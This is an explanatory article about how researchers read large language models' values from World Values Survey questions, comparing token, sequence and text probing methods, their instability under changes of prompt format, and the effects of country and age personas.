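# Rada Mihalcea and Siqi Shen on probing the values of large language models

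## How a language model's values are read from survey questions

Value probing is the practice of putting questions about values to a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and reading the model's preferences from its answers or from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. Most researchers borrow the questions from surveys that social scientists wrote for people. ("Probing" has a second meaning in AI research, where it refers to training classifiers on a model's internal activations. That technique plays no part here.)

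In *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) compared the three usual ways of reading a language model's values from survey questions. They found that all three give unstable results when a question's format changes but its meaning does not. They also tested whether the results respond to context and whether they are related to how a model judges actions.

Rada Mihalcea, Siqi Shen and Mehar Singh did this work at the University of Michigan, in Mihalcea's Language and Information Technologies lab, with co-authors at LG AI Research and the University of Illinois at Chicago. The group posted a preprint in July 2025 and published the final version that November at EMNLP, one of the main conferences on language technology. Shen and Mihalcea had been writing together since 2020, at first about software for counselling, and the ACL Anthology, an archive of papers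 in the field, lists nine joint papers on its page for Siqi Shen. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Large Language Models for Cultural Commonsense*, an earlier study by Shen, Logeswaran and colleagues (2024), found that models knew less about everyday life in Iran and Kenya than in China, India or the United States, and usually did better when asked in English than in the country's own language.

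### Why researchers give models human questionnaires

According to Shen and colleagues, one practical reason to measure a model's values is that a developer who wants to adjust them needs to check whether the adjustment worked. A model's values can also affect how well it serves different groups of users. A questionnaire written for people has a large advantage over new questions because thousands of people have already answered it, so researchers can compare the model's answers with those of Egyptians or Germans and see whose they resemble.

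Researchers who probe language models' values often take their questions from the World Values Survey (WVS). Ronald Inglehart, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, founded it, and its first wave was in 1981. According to the World Values Survey (2020), the project has interviewed representative national samples in almost 120 societies about democracy, religion, family, work, gender, migration and other topics. Shen and colleagues used the seventh wave, which ran from 2017 to 2022, and reported more than 129,000 respondents, but the European Values Study, a sister project that pools its data with the survey's, counts 97,220 people in 66 countries and territories for the same release. An eighth wave began in January 2024, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey* page.

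The World Values Survey's master questionnaire requires interviewers to read every question exactly as written, in the printed order and without explanation. Survey designers fix the wording and order because they know that both affect people's answers. Researchers who turn the survey into prompts for a language model have to make new choices about layout, labels and instructions, and they have no common standard to follow.

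Many researchers still use the WVS to evaluate language models. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, lists 25 studies that evaluate models with standardised surveys, and nine of those studies draw on the WVS. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) describes an experiment that put 101 questions derived from the WVS to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B.

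Geert Hofstede's and Shalom Schwartz's frameworks would also have worked. Hofstede's cultural dimensions rank countries on scales such as individualism versus collectivism, using a 24-item questionnaire. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) describes how this questionnaire is used on models. Schwartz's survey sorts individuals' values into ten basic types.

### The 206 questions

The core of the seventh-wave questionnaire has 259 questions in 13 topic blocks. Shen and colleagues kept 206, dropping those that depend on other questions or that an interviewer must tailor to the respondent's demographic details. The largest remaining groups were 45 questions on social capital and trust, 36 on political interest and participation, 24 on social values and attitudes, and 22 on ethical norms.

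Comparing these counts with the World Values Survey's questionnaire shows that the cuts removed all six questions in the block that measures "postmaterialism" and 21 of the 45 questions on social values. The postmaterialism block asks respondents to choose the most important national goal from a list and then the next most important from the same list, so the second answer depends on the first. The social values block includes a list of eleven qualities that children might learn at home. Respondents may choose at most five, so these answers also constrain each other.

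The questions that Shen and colleagues kept cover more than the word "values" suggests. The block on political participation has 36 numbered questions, the same number that they report keeping. Its questions cover how often the respondent reads a daily newspaper, whether they have signed a petition and how regularly they vote. These are a person's habits, and it is hard to say what a right or even a sincere answer from a language model would be. Libovický instead left out questions about income, health and personal experience and reworded others in general terms ("human life" for "your life"), which left 143. Shen and colleagues' headline figures average over their whole set, so some of the instability they measured may come from questions to which a model has no settled answer.

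### Three ways to read an answer

The survey's first question, for example, is about how important family is in the respondent's life, and it has four options, from "very important" to "not at all important". Shen and colleagues instruct the model to choose the option "that best matches your beliefs", then give it the question and the labelled options. From the model's response they derive a probability distribution over the four options, which they call a value representation. Its human counterpart is the share of a country's respondents who picked each option, so the two can be compared directly.

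**The token method** uses the model's probabilities for the option labels. A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The method looks only at the step right after the question and keeps only the logits of the labels, "A", "B" and so on. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

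$$p^{\text{token}}_i = \frac{e^{l_i}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}}$$

Here *l*ᵢ is the logit of label *i*, and the sum runs over the labels alone, so the method ignores any other way the model might have begun its answer. Even if the most likely opening was "As an AI", the method still returns a distribution over A to D, computed from whatever small probability the labels had. It therefore makes most sense for models that reliably answer with a bare label. Models treat "A" and "A" with a space in front as different tokens, and some, such as Bloomz, assign a higher probability to the version with the space. Shen and colleagues accounted for both versions.

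**The sequence method** scores the whole answer, "A. Strongly agree" instead of "A". Simply multiplying the probabilities of its tokens would put long options at a disadvantage, since every extra token can only lower the product. The method corrects for length by using perplexity, which is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For an answer of *T* tokens:

$$\text{ppl}_i = \Big(\prod_{k=1}^{T} P(t_k \mid \text{prompt}, t_1,\dots,t_{k-1})\Big)^{-1/T} \qquad p^{\text{seq}}_i = \frac{\text{ppl}_i^{-1}}{\sum_j \text{ppl}_j^{-1}}$$

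Answers that the model assigns a higher probability have lower perplexity, so using the inverse gives them more weight. When every option is a single token, the sequence method gives the same result as the token method. Because the model does not have to generate anything, the sequence method also works on text-completion models, which have not been trained to follow instructions.

The geometric mean shrinks the gaps between the options. Once the label "A" is in place, the words after it are close to certain, because they follow that label in the prompt. These near-certain tokens pull the average for every option towards one. The sequence method therefore tends to give flatter distributions than the token method, and a flat distribution can change less when the prompt changes.

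**The text method** lets the model write its answer, repeats this *N* times, and counts how often each option comes up:

$$p^{\text{text}}_i = \frac{n_i}{N}$$

Shen and colleagues sampled ten answers per prompt at temperature 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and extracted the option label from each answer. When an answer contained no valid label, because the model refused or rambled, they divided that answer's count equally among all the options. This cannot change which option ranks first, but it makes a model that always refuses look the same as one that chooses every option equally often.

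An invented example shows how far the methods can differ on the same model and prompt. Suppose the model gives the four labels probabilities of 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05 as the first token of its answer, and the other 0.50 goes to tokens that begin a refusal. Each full option is four tokens long, and each of the three tokens after the label has probability 1 once the label is given.

| Option | Probability as first token | Token method | Sequence method | Text method, average over many draws |
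|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.425 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.225 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.175 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.175 |

Option A ranks first each time, but a researcher using the token method would report a clear preference, and one using the sequence method only a slight one. This difference matters little for finding the model's top answer, but it matters a good deal for comparing the spread of the model's answers with the spread of opinion in a country.

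### What a handful of samples can miss

The text method is the easiest to interpret because it counts answers a user might see, but its weakness is sampling noise. Shen and colleagues illustrate this with a common set-up that samples five answers at temperature 0.7 and takes a majority vote. *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (AlKhamissi, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2024) used this set-up to compare models with survey respondents in Egypt and the United States.

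A model might give the two options of a survey question probabilities of 10% and 90%. Sampling at temperature *T* raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. With *T* = 0.7 the power is about 1.43, which turns 0.1 into 0.037 and 0.9 into 0.860. After rescaling, the rarer option has a probability of only about 4%. The chance that five draws all miss it is about 81%, so this set-up usually records no sign of a view to which the model gives a 10% probability. When the rarer option does turn up once or twice, the majority vote discards it.

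Shen and colleagues do better by taking ten draws at temperature 1.0. The rarer option then keeps its full 10% probability, and the chance that all ten draws miss it is 0.9^10, or about 35%.

Ten draws still give only a rough estimate. For an option with a true probability of 50%, the share observed in ten draws has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. Ten draws can also put the wrong option ahead. If the true split is 60 to 40, two separate sets of ten draws from the same prompt will have opposite majorities about 21% of the time, leaving ties aside. So part of any difference that the text method finds between two versions of a prompt would have appeared even if the model's probabilities had not changed. Averaging over several prompts, as Shen and colleagues do in some of their tests, reduces the problem.

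Libovický measured how many samples a stable comparison needs, using Llama 3 and the survey's American respondents. A measure based on average answers stabilized after about 100 samples, while one based on the full distribution of answers needed several hundred. Few studies draw nearly that many. Of the 25 in Libovický's list, seven drew a single answer per question, and three more used greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token and so gives one fixed answer. Five read the model's answer probabilities directly, which avoids sampling noise.

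### The models, and why they are all open

Reading probabilities directly requires access that many developers do not give. The token method requires the model's scores for every option label at the first step of the answer. The sequence method also requires the probability of each token in a text that the researcher supplies. The text method requires only a chatbot's ordinary output. Shen and colleagues could not have compared all three methods on closed models such as ChatGPT, which do not provide full token probabilities, so they left those models out. They ran every model on their own hardware and only in English.

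They tested Bloomz, Falcon and Mistral at 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), Llama 3.2 at 3 billion, Llama 3.1 at 8 and 70 billion, and Qwen2.5 at 3, 7, 14 and 72 billion. Most were instruction-tuned, meaning their developers had trained them further to follow requests. The group also tested some text-completion versions of Mistral, Llama and Qwen.

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier and are far behind the leading models of late 2026. The formulas work for any model whose probabilities researchers can inspect, but the measured instability may not hold for newer models, especially since the larger models tested gave steadier answers than the smaller ones. Researchers outside the companies mostly have to use the text method for the leading closed models, which adds sampling noise to the results.

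## Robustness: whether the answer survives a change of format

A value representation is robust if it stays nearly the same when the format of a question changes but its meaning does not. Shen and colleagues argue that value probing depends on robustness. If a model treats family as very important, it should choose "very important" whether that option is labeled A or D. If the choice changes with the letter, a researcher who used another layout would have reported different values for the same model.

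People's survey answers also shift with the framing and order of the questions, and nobody concludes that people have no values. Shen and colleagues accept this, but reply that a model's answers still should not differ drastically when only the format has changed. They add that using more prompts does not solve the problem. Mihalcea's lab averaged over eight prompts in an earlier study of age and values. Such an average is steadier than a single answer, but it can hide disagreement among the answers.

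The reply depends on how large the shifts are, and Shen and colleagues did not test people with the same changes. Other researchers' comparisons suggest that models are much less consistent than people. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answer scale moved models' average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, while order effects in human surveys are generally modest. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) cite a study by Meyer and colleagues that gave 56 models and about 22,500 people questionnaires in which some statements indicate a trait and others indicate its opposite. People who agreed with one kind of statement tended to disagree with the other (correlations between -0.69 and -0.82), whereas models that agreed with one kind tended to agree with the other too (+0.61 to +0.81).

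### Three prompts and two changes to the options

Shen and colleagues wrote three versions of the prompt, all with the same instruction. The default version gives the question and the options and ends with "Answer:". The prefixed version also supplies the start of the model's reply, "Certainly! I would select option", so that models that would otherwise refuse or begin with a full sentence are more likely to give a label next. The one-shot version first shows a solved example that asks which animal lives in the water and gives the answer "D. Fish". The example is unrelated to values, but its answer could nudge a model towards the label D. Shen and colleagues left out typos and swapped words, which other researchers test, because they wanted only well-formed questions.

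They also changed the options in two ways to test for selection bias, a model's tendency to choose an option because of its label or position. One change reverses the order, so that "Very important" goes with D instead of A. The other replaces the letters with other labels, such as 0, 1, 2 and 3. Shen and colleagues took the distinction between label and position from *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023), which traced selection bias mainly to the labels and found the effect of position less regular. The favoured label differs between models. According to Didenko and colleagues, the 2023 paper found that LLaMA-30B chose A for 34.6% of a balanced set of 1,000 questions and D for only 15.8%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo chose C most often. The reversal test does not isolate the effect of position, because "Very important" also gets a new letter, so a model that tends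 to choose A whatever its position would fail too.

Value questions have no correct answer, so accuracy cannot measure the damage. Shen and colleagues used two other measures. The mismatch rate is the share of questions on which the top answer differs between two versions of the prompt. For scale, two random picks from four options differ 75% of the time. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) distance compares the whole distributions *p* and *q*:

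$$\text{JS}(p,q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_i p_i\log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i q_i\log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}}\qquad m_i=\frac{p_i+q_i}{2}$$

With logarithms to base 2, the JS distance runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that share no option. Shen and colleagues show why it is needed with an example in which a question's two options get probabilities of 10% and 90% under one prompt and 40% and 60% under another. The top answer is the same, so there is no mismatch, but the JS distance is about 0.30.

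Both measures ignore the order of the options. A move from "very important" to "rather important" counts as much as a move to "not at all important", although a survey researcher would consider the first move much smaller. A high mismatch rate therefore shows that the top answer is unstable, but some of the changes may be between neighbouring options.

### How much the answers changed

Shen and colleagues tested the prompt styles by comparing each pair and averaging the results. With the token method, which reads the probabilities of the option labels, the mismatch rate ranged from 0.136 for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to 0.659 for the text-completion version of Mistral. The rates for the 13 models in their table average 0.42, so a new prompt style changed the top answer on about two questions in five.

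Larger models were more consistent with all three methods. In the Llama 3.1 family, the token method's mismatch rate fell from 0.599 for the instruction-tuned model with 8 billion parameters to 0.217 for the one with 70 billion. In the Qwen family, the versions with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters all scored between 0.32 and 0.37, and most of the improvement came with the largest model. Shen and colleagues recommend using several prompts even for the largest models.

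The sequence method, which scores the whole text of each answer, changed least overall. It had the lowest JS distance on every model and the lowest mismatch rate on Bloomz, Falcon and Mistral. The text method, which counts sampled answers, was not reliably steadier than the token method. This was surprising because *Look at the Text* (2024) had argued, mainly from tests of factual knowledge, that instruction-tuned models are more robust when researchers read their written answers rather than first-token probabilities.

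The comparison is somewhat unfair to the text method, because drawing only ten answers per prompt adds noise that raises its mismatch rate. For the tests of selection bias, Shen and colleagues first averaged over the three prompt styles, which tripled the number of draws behind each text result. In those tests the text method did beat the token method on the Llama and Qwen families, perhaps partly because there was less sampling noise.

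Averaging over prompts did not remove selection bias. All three methods still gave noticeably different answers when the options changed order or labels. The sequence method was again the most stable, and larger models again did better.

Models that were sensitive to the prompt style also tended to be sensitive to changes in the options, such as their order. Across the 13 models, the correlation between the two mismatch rates was 0.90 for the token method, 0.65 for the sequence method and 0.93 for the text method. For JS distance, the correlations were 0.53, 0.89 and 0.89. Shen and colleagues describe the link as strong for all methods, but the token method's JS distance correlation of 0.53 is not statistically significant (p = 0.065). Model size probably explains some of the link, since larger models did better on both kinds of test.

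A coding mistake can distort the results as much as any of these changes. Shen and colleagues found that reading the label tokens without a leading space, instead of those with one, could by itself produce a mismatch rate above 0.5, even with the same model and prompt. The text method avoids this problem because it uses the finished answer.

### Removing the label bias

If a model simply favours certain labels, it should be possible to measure that bias and subtract it. Shen and colleagues tried this with a version of PriDe, the correction method that *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* introduced. They put each question to the model with the options in every rotated order, so that each option text appeared once beside each label, and did this for all three prompt styles. A four-option question therefore needed 12 prompts. A label that gets extra probability whatever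 text stands beside it has a bias in its favour, which the method removes from the model's answer.

The table gives their results for six of the 13 models, using the token method and comparing prompt styles.

| Model | Mismatch before | Mismatch after | JS distance before | JS distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.136 | 0.117 | 0.139 | 0.119 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 0.217 | 0.175 | 0.194 | 0.142 |
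| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.322 | 0.227 | 0.293 | 0.224 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.599 | 0.270 | 0.473 | 0.268 |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 0.574 | 0.403 | 0.310 | 0.037 |
| Mistral-7B (text completion) | 0.659 | 0.476 | 0.358 | 0.118 |

The correction lowered every model's mismatch rate, and the average over all 13 models fell from 0.42 to 0.27. The rate for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell by more than half, while Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had little room to improve. Label bias therefore accounts for a good part of the instability, but ten models still had a mismatch rate above 0.2. Shen and colleagues had already used every rotation, the most thorough and compute-intensive form of the method, so they concluded that the problem needs a more targeted solution.

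After the correction, Falcon's JS distance was only 0.037, the lowest in the full table, yet its top answer still changed on 40% of the questions. This can happen only if the leading options are almost tied. On a two-option question, a JS distance of 0.037 is roughly the difference between 52/48 and 48/52. The correction seems to have removed a preference for labels and left very little preference among the answers themselves.

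Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, had found the same pattern on a larger scale. They put questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey to 43 models, and the order and labels of the options largely determined the answers. When they randomised the order, every model's answers moved towards an even spread over the options. This also undermines claims about whom a model represents, because a model with evenly spread answers will appear closest to whichever group has the most evenly divided opinions.

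### Is the sequence method really more stable?

Near-ties also matter for the sequence method, whose advantage is clearest on JS distance. Shen and colleagues do not separate real stability from the method's tendency to flatten distributions, but an invented example shows how large that effect can be.

Suppose one prompt gives two options label probabilities of 70% and 30%, and another prompt reverses them. Each answer is four tokens long, and the three tokens after the label have probability 1. The sequence method takes the fourth root of each label's probability, which gives 0.915 and 0.740, and rescales these roots to add up to one.

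| | First prompt | Second prompt | JS distance | Top answer changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token method | 70/30 | 30/70 | 0.34 | yes |
| Sequence method | 55/45 | 45/55 | 0.09 | yes |

The JS distance falls by almost three quarters, even though the model's behaviour has not changed and its top answer still flips. A lower JS distance is therefore weak evidence that the sequence method measures something more stable.

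The lower mismatch rates on Bloomz, Falcon and Mistral are better evidence, because flattening alone does not change which option scores highest when the answers are equally long. Unequal lengths complicate this too. If the words after the label are certain, a six-token answer whose label has a probability of 40% scores higher than a four-token answer whose label has 50%. The longer option would keep this advantage in every version of the prompt, so the top answer could be stable for a reason unrelated to values. A researcher who chooses the sequence method for its robustness should at least also report the mismatch rate and check whether longer options win more often.

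### Evidence from later studies

Later work confirms that format matters and helps show which changes do the most harm. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) tested models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on three sets of factual questions and three sets of value or opinion questions, including the WVS. For each question, they calculated the share of prompt versions that produced the model's most common answer. They sampled at temperature 0, so random variation between draws should have little effect.

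The average share was 0.849 for factual questions and 0.787 for value questions. Replacing words with near-synonyms reduced the share only slightly for both kinds. Changes to spacing, capitals and layout reduced it to 0.873 for factual questions and 0.743 for value questions. A model that knows the answer to a factual question can rely on that knowledge when the layout changes, but it may have less to rely on when the question is about values.

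Kamal and colleagues found by far the lowest figures, 0.485 for factual questions and 0.328 for value questions, when they changed the order of the options. Both figures need caution because the paper explains how substituted labels were converted back to the original letters but does not describe the same step for reordered options. If they compared letters instead of the option texts, a model that correctly followed the text would look inconsistent.

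Other studies, however, leave little doubt that the order of options matters. Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, tested nine models and found that all of them favoured the last option. *QSTN* (2025) reports that, in that study, Llama-3.1-8B chose the same option over 20 times more often when it came last than when it came first. Larger models such as Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro were more consistent. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *STONIC*, had open models choose between two responses presented in both orders. The order significantly affected the choices in all 18 model set-ups that gave enough usable data, and the share of choices for option A ranged from about 39% to 66%.

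A researcher may care less about a model's exact score than about whether it is more traditional or more secular than another model. GYROval, a benchmark by Didenko and colleagues, tests whether such rankings hold. It has 224 short scenarios, each with two acceptable actions that express opposite values, such as obedience and personal freedom. The scenarios vary the topic and the model's role, which may be to advise someone, act as an agent, choose for a person or judge another person's behaviour. The 20 models tested include GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are all more recent than any model Shen and colleagues tested.

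The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.573 when the models acted as agents and 0.797 when they judged someone else, a difference of 0.224. The average varied by 0.207 between topics. The ranking of the models was more stable, but mainly at the top and bottom. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role, while some models in the middle moved by 9 to 14 places.

This result does not answer Shen and colleagues. A new role or topic changes the meaning of a question, so a person with stable values might also answer differently. Didenko and colleagues used a single prompt template and kept the options in a fixed order. In 141 scenarios, they could identify from the wording which answer counted towards the score, and in 129 of those it was the second option. A model that tended to choose the second option would therefore score high in every role and topic, and the ranking would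 look stable because of a format bias. Didenko and colleagues acknowledge that such a preference would shift a model's scores and plan a new run with both orders.

Two of their other tests come closer to changing the format alone. They translated the scenarios into Russian for 11 models, which moved the average model's score by only 0.029 on one scale and 0.036 on the other. Turning on step-by-step reasoning in five models left 90% to 97% of the choices unchanged. Recent models may well answer concrete scenarios more consistently than older models answered abstract survey questions, but establishing this would take a test that reorders and relabels the options.

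*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026), which Mihalcea co-authored, made a larger change of format, from a rating scale to a written answer. The researchers wrote 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, for example by detaining people without charge after a rise in threats. They translated these into seven more languages, for a total of 1,152. Eleven models rated the government's action from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse) and also responded in a free paragraph, which GPT-4.1 graded on the same scale.

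The two formats often gave different results, but the gap varied by model. The distributions were close for Qwen 2.5 72B and far apart for Llama 3.3 70B. On 20 English scenarios that four graduate students also rated, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.14 points above the human average on the rating scale and 0.60 points below it in its written answers. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.24 points above the average on the rating scale and 0.85 above it in its written answers. The two models' views of state power therefore looked almost the same in the ratings but not in the written answers.

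Samway and colleagues stress that none of the models differed significantly from the students on the rating scale, while nine of the eleven did in their written answers. That contrast is weaker than it sounds, because for some models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, the gap was larger on the rating scale but did not reach significance. The students also disagreed widely among themselves, with average ratings from 2.10 to 3.60. The shifts within each model are more informative, although the two formats do not measure quite the same thing, since a paragraph leaves room for conditions and reasons that a single number cannot express.

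Language made a large difference in this study, unlike in GYROval. Most models' written answers endorsed restrictions more in Chinese and Hindi than in English, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's average was 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. Machine translation may have altered some scenarios, but Samway and colleagues translated the scenarios back into English and found that the Hindi and Chinese versions preserved the meaning well.

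## Expressiveness: whether probed values respond to country and age

Shen and colleagues argue that value probing needs a second standard besides robustness: expressiveness, meaning how much information a value representation carries. Their extreme example is a probe that gives every option equal weight, whatever the question. It would pass any test of robustness because its results would never change, but it would reveal nothing about the model. They test expressiveness by checking whether the representation responds to relevant context, such as a country, and whether it is related to the model's ratings of actions.

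### Giving the model a country

The context test uses demographic prompting, which tells the model to answer as a person from a given country or group. Shen and colleagues chose the United States, Germany, Czechia, China, Mexico and Egypt, which belong to different cultural groups on the Inglehart–Welzel map, a map that places countries by their answers to the WVS. The researchers asked each question with and without a persona from the country, and measured whether the persona brought the model's answers closer to those of the country's respondents. To limit the effect of format, they averaged over three prompt styles and three versions of the options, for a total of 54 prompts per question across the six countries.

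They measured closeness with Earth Mover's Distance (EMD). It treats two distributions as piles of earth and gives the least work that turns one pile into the other, where work is the amount moved times the number of places it moves. Shifting 10% of the probability from "very important" to "rather important" costs 0.1, and shifting it three places to "not at all important" costs 0.3. EMD therefore takes the order of the options into account, which the JS distance does not. For *N* options in a fixed order, it equals the sum of the gaps between the running totals of the two distributions, and the alignment score *a* rescales it:

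$$\text{EMD}(p,q)=\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\Big|\sum_{i=1}^{k}(p_i-q_i)\Big| \qquad a(p,q)=1-\frac{\text{EMD}(p,q)}{N-1}$$

The largest possible EMD is *N* − 1, when all the weight has to cross the whole scale, so the score runs from 0 to 1, with 1 for identical distributions. Here is an invented example:

| | A | B | C | D | EMD from humans | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human respondents | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% | – | – |
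| Model, no country given | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 1.25 | 0.58 |
| Model, country given | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0.25 | 0.92 |

Without a country, the model's running totals are 10%, 30% and 60%, against 50%, 80% and 95% for the humans. The gaps of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.35 add up to an EMD of 1.25. Shen and colleagues report the fall in EMD as the improvement, here 1.00.

### Nearly all the answers moved closer

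The group ran this test on ten instruction-tuned models with all three probing methods. When the prompt gave a country, 29 of the 30 combinations of model and method moved closer to the human answers. The exception was the text method on Llama 3.2 3B. The real gains were much smaller than the one in the example. They were no more than about 0.25, equivalent to moving a quarter of the probability by one option.

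The token method showed the largest gain on most models. The text method gained less on Falcon, Mistral and some of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-70B. The paper's abstract describes demographic context as having "little effect" on the text method. This overstates the results, since the text method improved on nine of the ten models.

Shen and colleagues conclude that the country changes the model's underlying behaviour but the generated text does not faithfully reflect this. One could equally argue that the label probabilities are the less faithful measure. Users see the text, and if it hardly changes, a shift in the probabilities may have little practical importance. If a model answers with only a label, its label probabilities and generated text should roughly agree. A gap between them therefore suggests that the model often begins its answer some other way, which makes the label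 probabilities less informative.

The flattening that makes the sequence method look more robust also shrinks any response to a country, so the token method's lead over it calls for some caution. If a persona reversed the label probabilities in the earlier 70/30 example, the shift would be 0.40 under the token method but only about 0.11 under the sequence method.

### Would an irrelevant persona have helped too?

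Shen and colleagues compared a country persona with no persona, but did not test a persona that should make no difference, which would have served as a placebo. Any change in the probed values may therefore be unrelated to the country.

Mukherjee, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?*, ran such a control on Llama 3, Mistral, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Their prompts described a person by one of nine details, some related to culture (such as country, name or favourite food) and some not (such as house number, favourite planet or favourite programming language). They tried 30 versions of each detail in five wordings, on 50 questions from each of four datasets, which made 270,000 answers per model. Answers should have varied with culture on the two datasets about etiquette and culture-dependent inferences, but not on the two about science and common-sense ethics.

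If a model used the details sensibly, cultural details would change its answers most on the cultural datasets, and a house number would change little on any dataset. Only GPT-4 showed this pattern. The other three models varied as much with irrelevant details as with cultural ones. In the published version, Mukherjee and colleagues question cultural prompting only for models that arbitrary details easily sway, and add that some questions in the supposedly neutral datasets were culturally sensitive. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) reports more favourable results for GPT-4o and Claude on two rating tasks. Demographic details had more systematic effects than placebo details, although some placebo changes were larger.

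Shen and colleagues knew of the placebo study but kept demographic prompting because it is the most common way to give a model a persona and resembles what users do. They averaged over formats to reduce noise. Their result is also harder to dismiss as a placebo effect than a mere change in answers would be, because random changes would not bring 29 of 30 combinations closer to the human data.

Flatter answers, however, could improve alignment without any knowledge of the country. Suppose a model puts all its weight on option D while the humans answer 50/30/15/5, as in the example above, which gives an EMD of 2.25. If an irrelevant detail made the model choose evenly among the options, the EMD would fall to 0.75, an improvement of 1.50. The meaningless probe that gives every option equal weight would get the same alignment score on this question. A useful second control would test whether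 a persona from Egypt brings the answers closer to those of Egyptian respondents than a persona from Germany does. Shen and colleagues report only the average over all six countries, so their result could reflect either knowledge of a country or a general move towards more human-looking answers.

### An earlier study of age

Mihalcea's lab had already tried demographic prompting with age. *The Generation Gap* (Liu, Maturi and colleagues, 2024), which Shen and Mihalcea co-authored, compared six models with WVS respondents from 62 countries in six age groups. The models, which included ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), Mistral and Vicuna, are now mostly of historical interest.

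The researchers averaged each model's answers over eight prompts. They justified this by noting that on 95.5% of questions, more than half of the eight answers fell on the same option or its neighbours. This standard is lenient because on a four-point scale, an option and its neighbours can cover three of the four options. For each of 13 topics, they then reduced the averages to three dimensions and ranked the age groups by their distance from the model.

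In the United States, the models' values were generally closer to those of younger people. The pattern was similar in China on most topics, but less clear in Ethiopia and Nigeria. On some questions, a model's answer was closest to that of younger people but still far from every age group's.

Liu and colleagues next added a sentence such as "Suppose you are from [country]" and an age range to the prompt. For ChatGPT and American respondents, this did not improve results on eight of the 13 topics. One success was a question about radio news, where the model's answers indicated more frequent use when the prompt gave an older age.

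A closer match may be undesirable, as the same kind of question shows. Older Americans use social media for news less than younger ones, but many still use it, so a chatbot that assumed an older user relied on the radio would often be wrong. Liu and colleagues therefore warn against applying a group's average to individuals, which can reinforce stereotypes. They recommend that a model adapt to what a person shows in conversation, for example by explaining new terms when the user seems confused.

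### Three kinds of pluralistic alignment

Whether a model should match a group's values depends on the model's purpose. Pluralistic alignment means designing AI systems to serve or represent people whose values differ, instead of one averaged set of preferences. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) distinguish three forms.

- **Overton pluralism** means that a model presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that a public considers acceptable. It suits advice on contested matters.
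- **Steerable pluralism** means that a model faithfully reflects a particular perspective when asked to, such as a philosophical school or a culture. It suits users who want to customise a model.
- **Distributional pluralism** means that a model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 30% of Germans pick an option, a model that represents Germans picks it 30% of the time. It suits simulations of public opinion, but a general-purpose chatbot has no obvious population to match.

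Survey probes are best suited to measuring distributional pluralism, because researchers can compare a value representation directly with the shares of respondents who chose each option. Sorensen and colleagues suggest using opinion polls for this purpose and recommend comparing full distributions instead of average answers. Demographic prompting tests steerability, at least toward the perspectives of surveyed groups. Neither method can measure Overton pluralism, because each answer to a multiple-choice question contains only one view, even if the model picks every option equally often. Measuring or training Overton pluralism requires longer answers, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training one small model to include several perspectives in its responses.

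An unstable probe can change which population a model appears to represent. The table below scores the invented model from the comparison of the three probing methods, with its refusals and four-token answers, against two invented countries. Respondents in country X answer 50/30/15/5, and those in country Y answer 30/30/20/20.

| Method | Model's distribution | Score against X | Score against Y |
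|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 60/20/10/10 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Sequence | 33/25/21/21 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Text | 42.5/22.5/17.5/17.5 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

With the same model and prompt, the token method indicates that the model represents country X, while the other two methods indicate country Y. Changing the format can have a similar effect.

Comparisons over time have the same weakness. Sorensen and colleagues argue, based on their own experiments and others' work, that standard alignment training may reduce distributional pluralism. Testing this requires a probe that works equally well before and after the training. Shen and colleagues found that in most cases text-completion models changed their top answer more often than the instruction-tuned versions did, because their options were closer to a tie, even though their distributions moved less. The probe's errors therefore differ between the two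 versions being compared.

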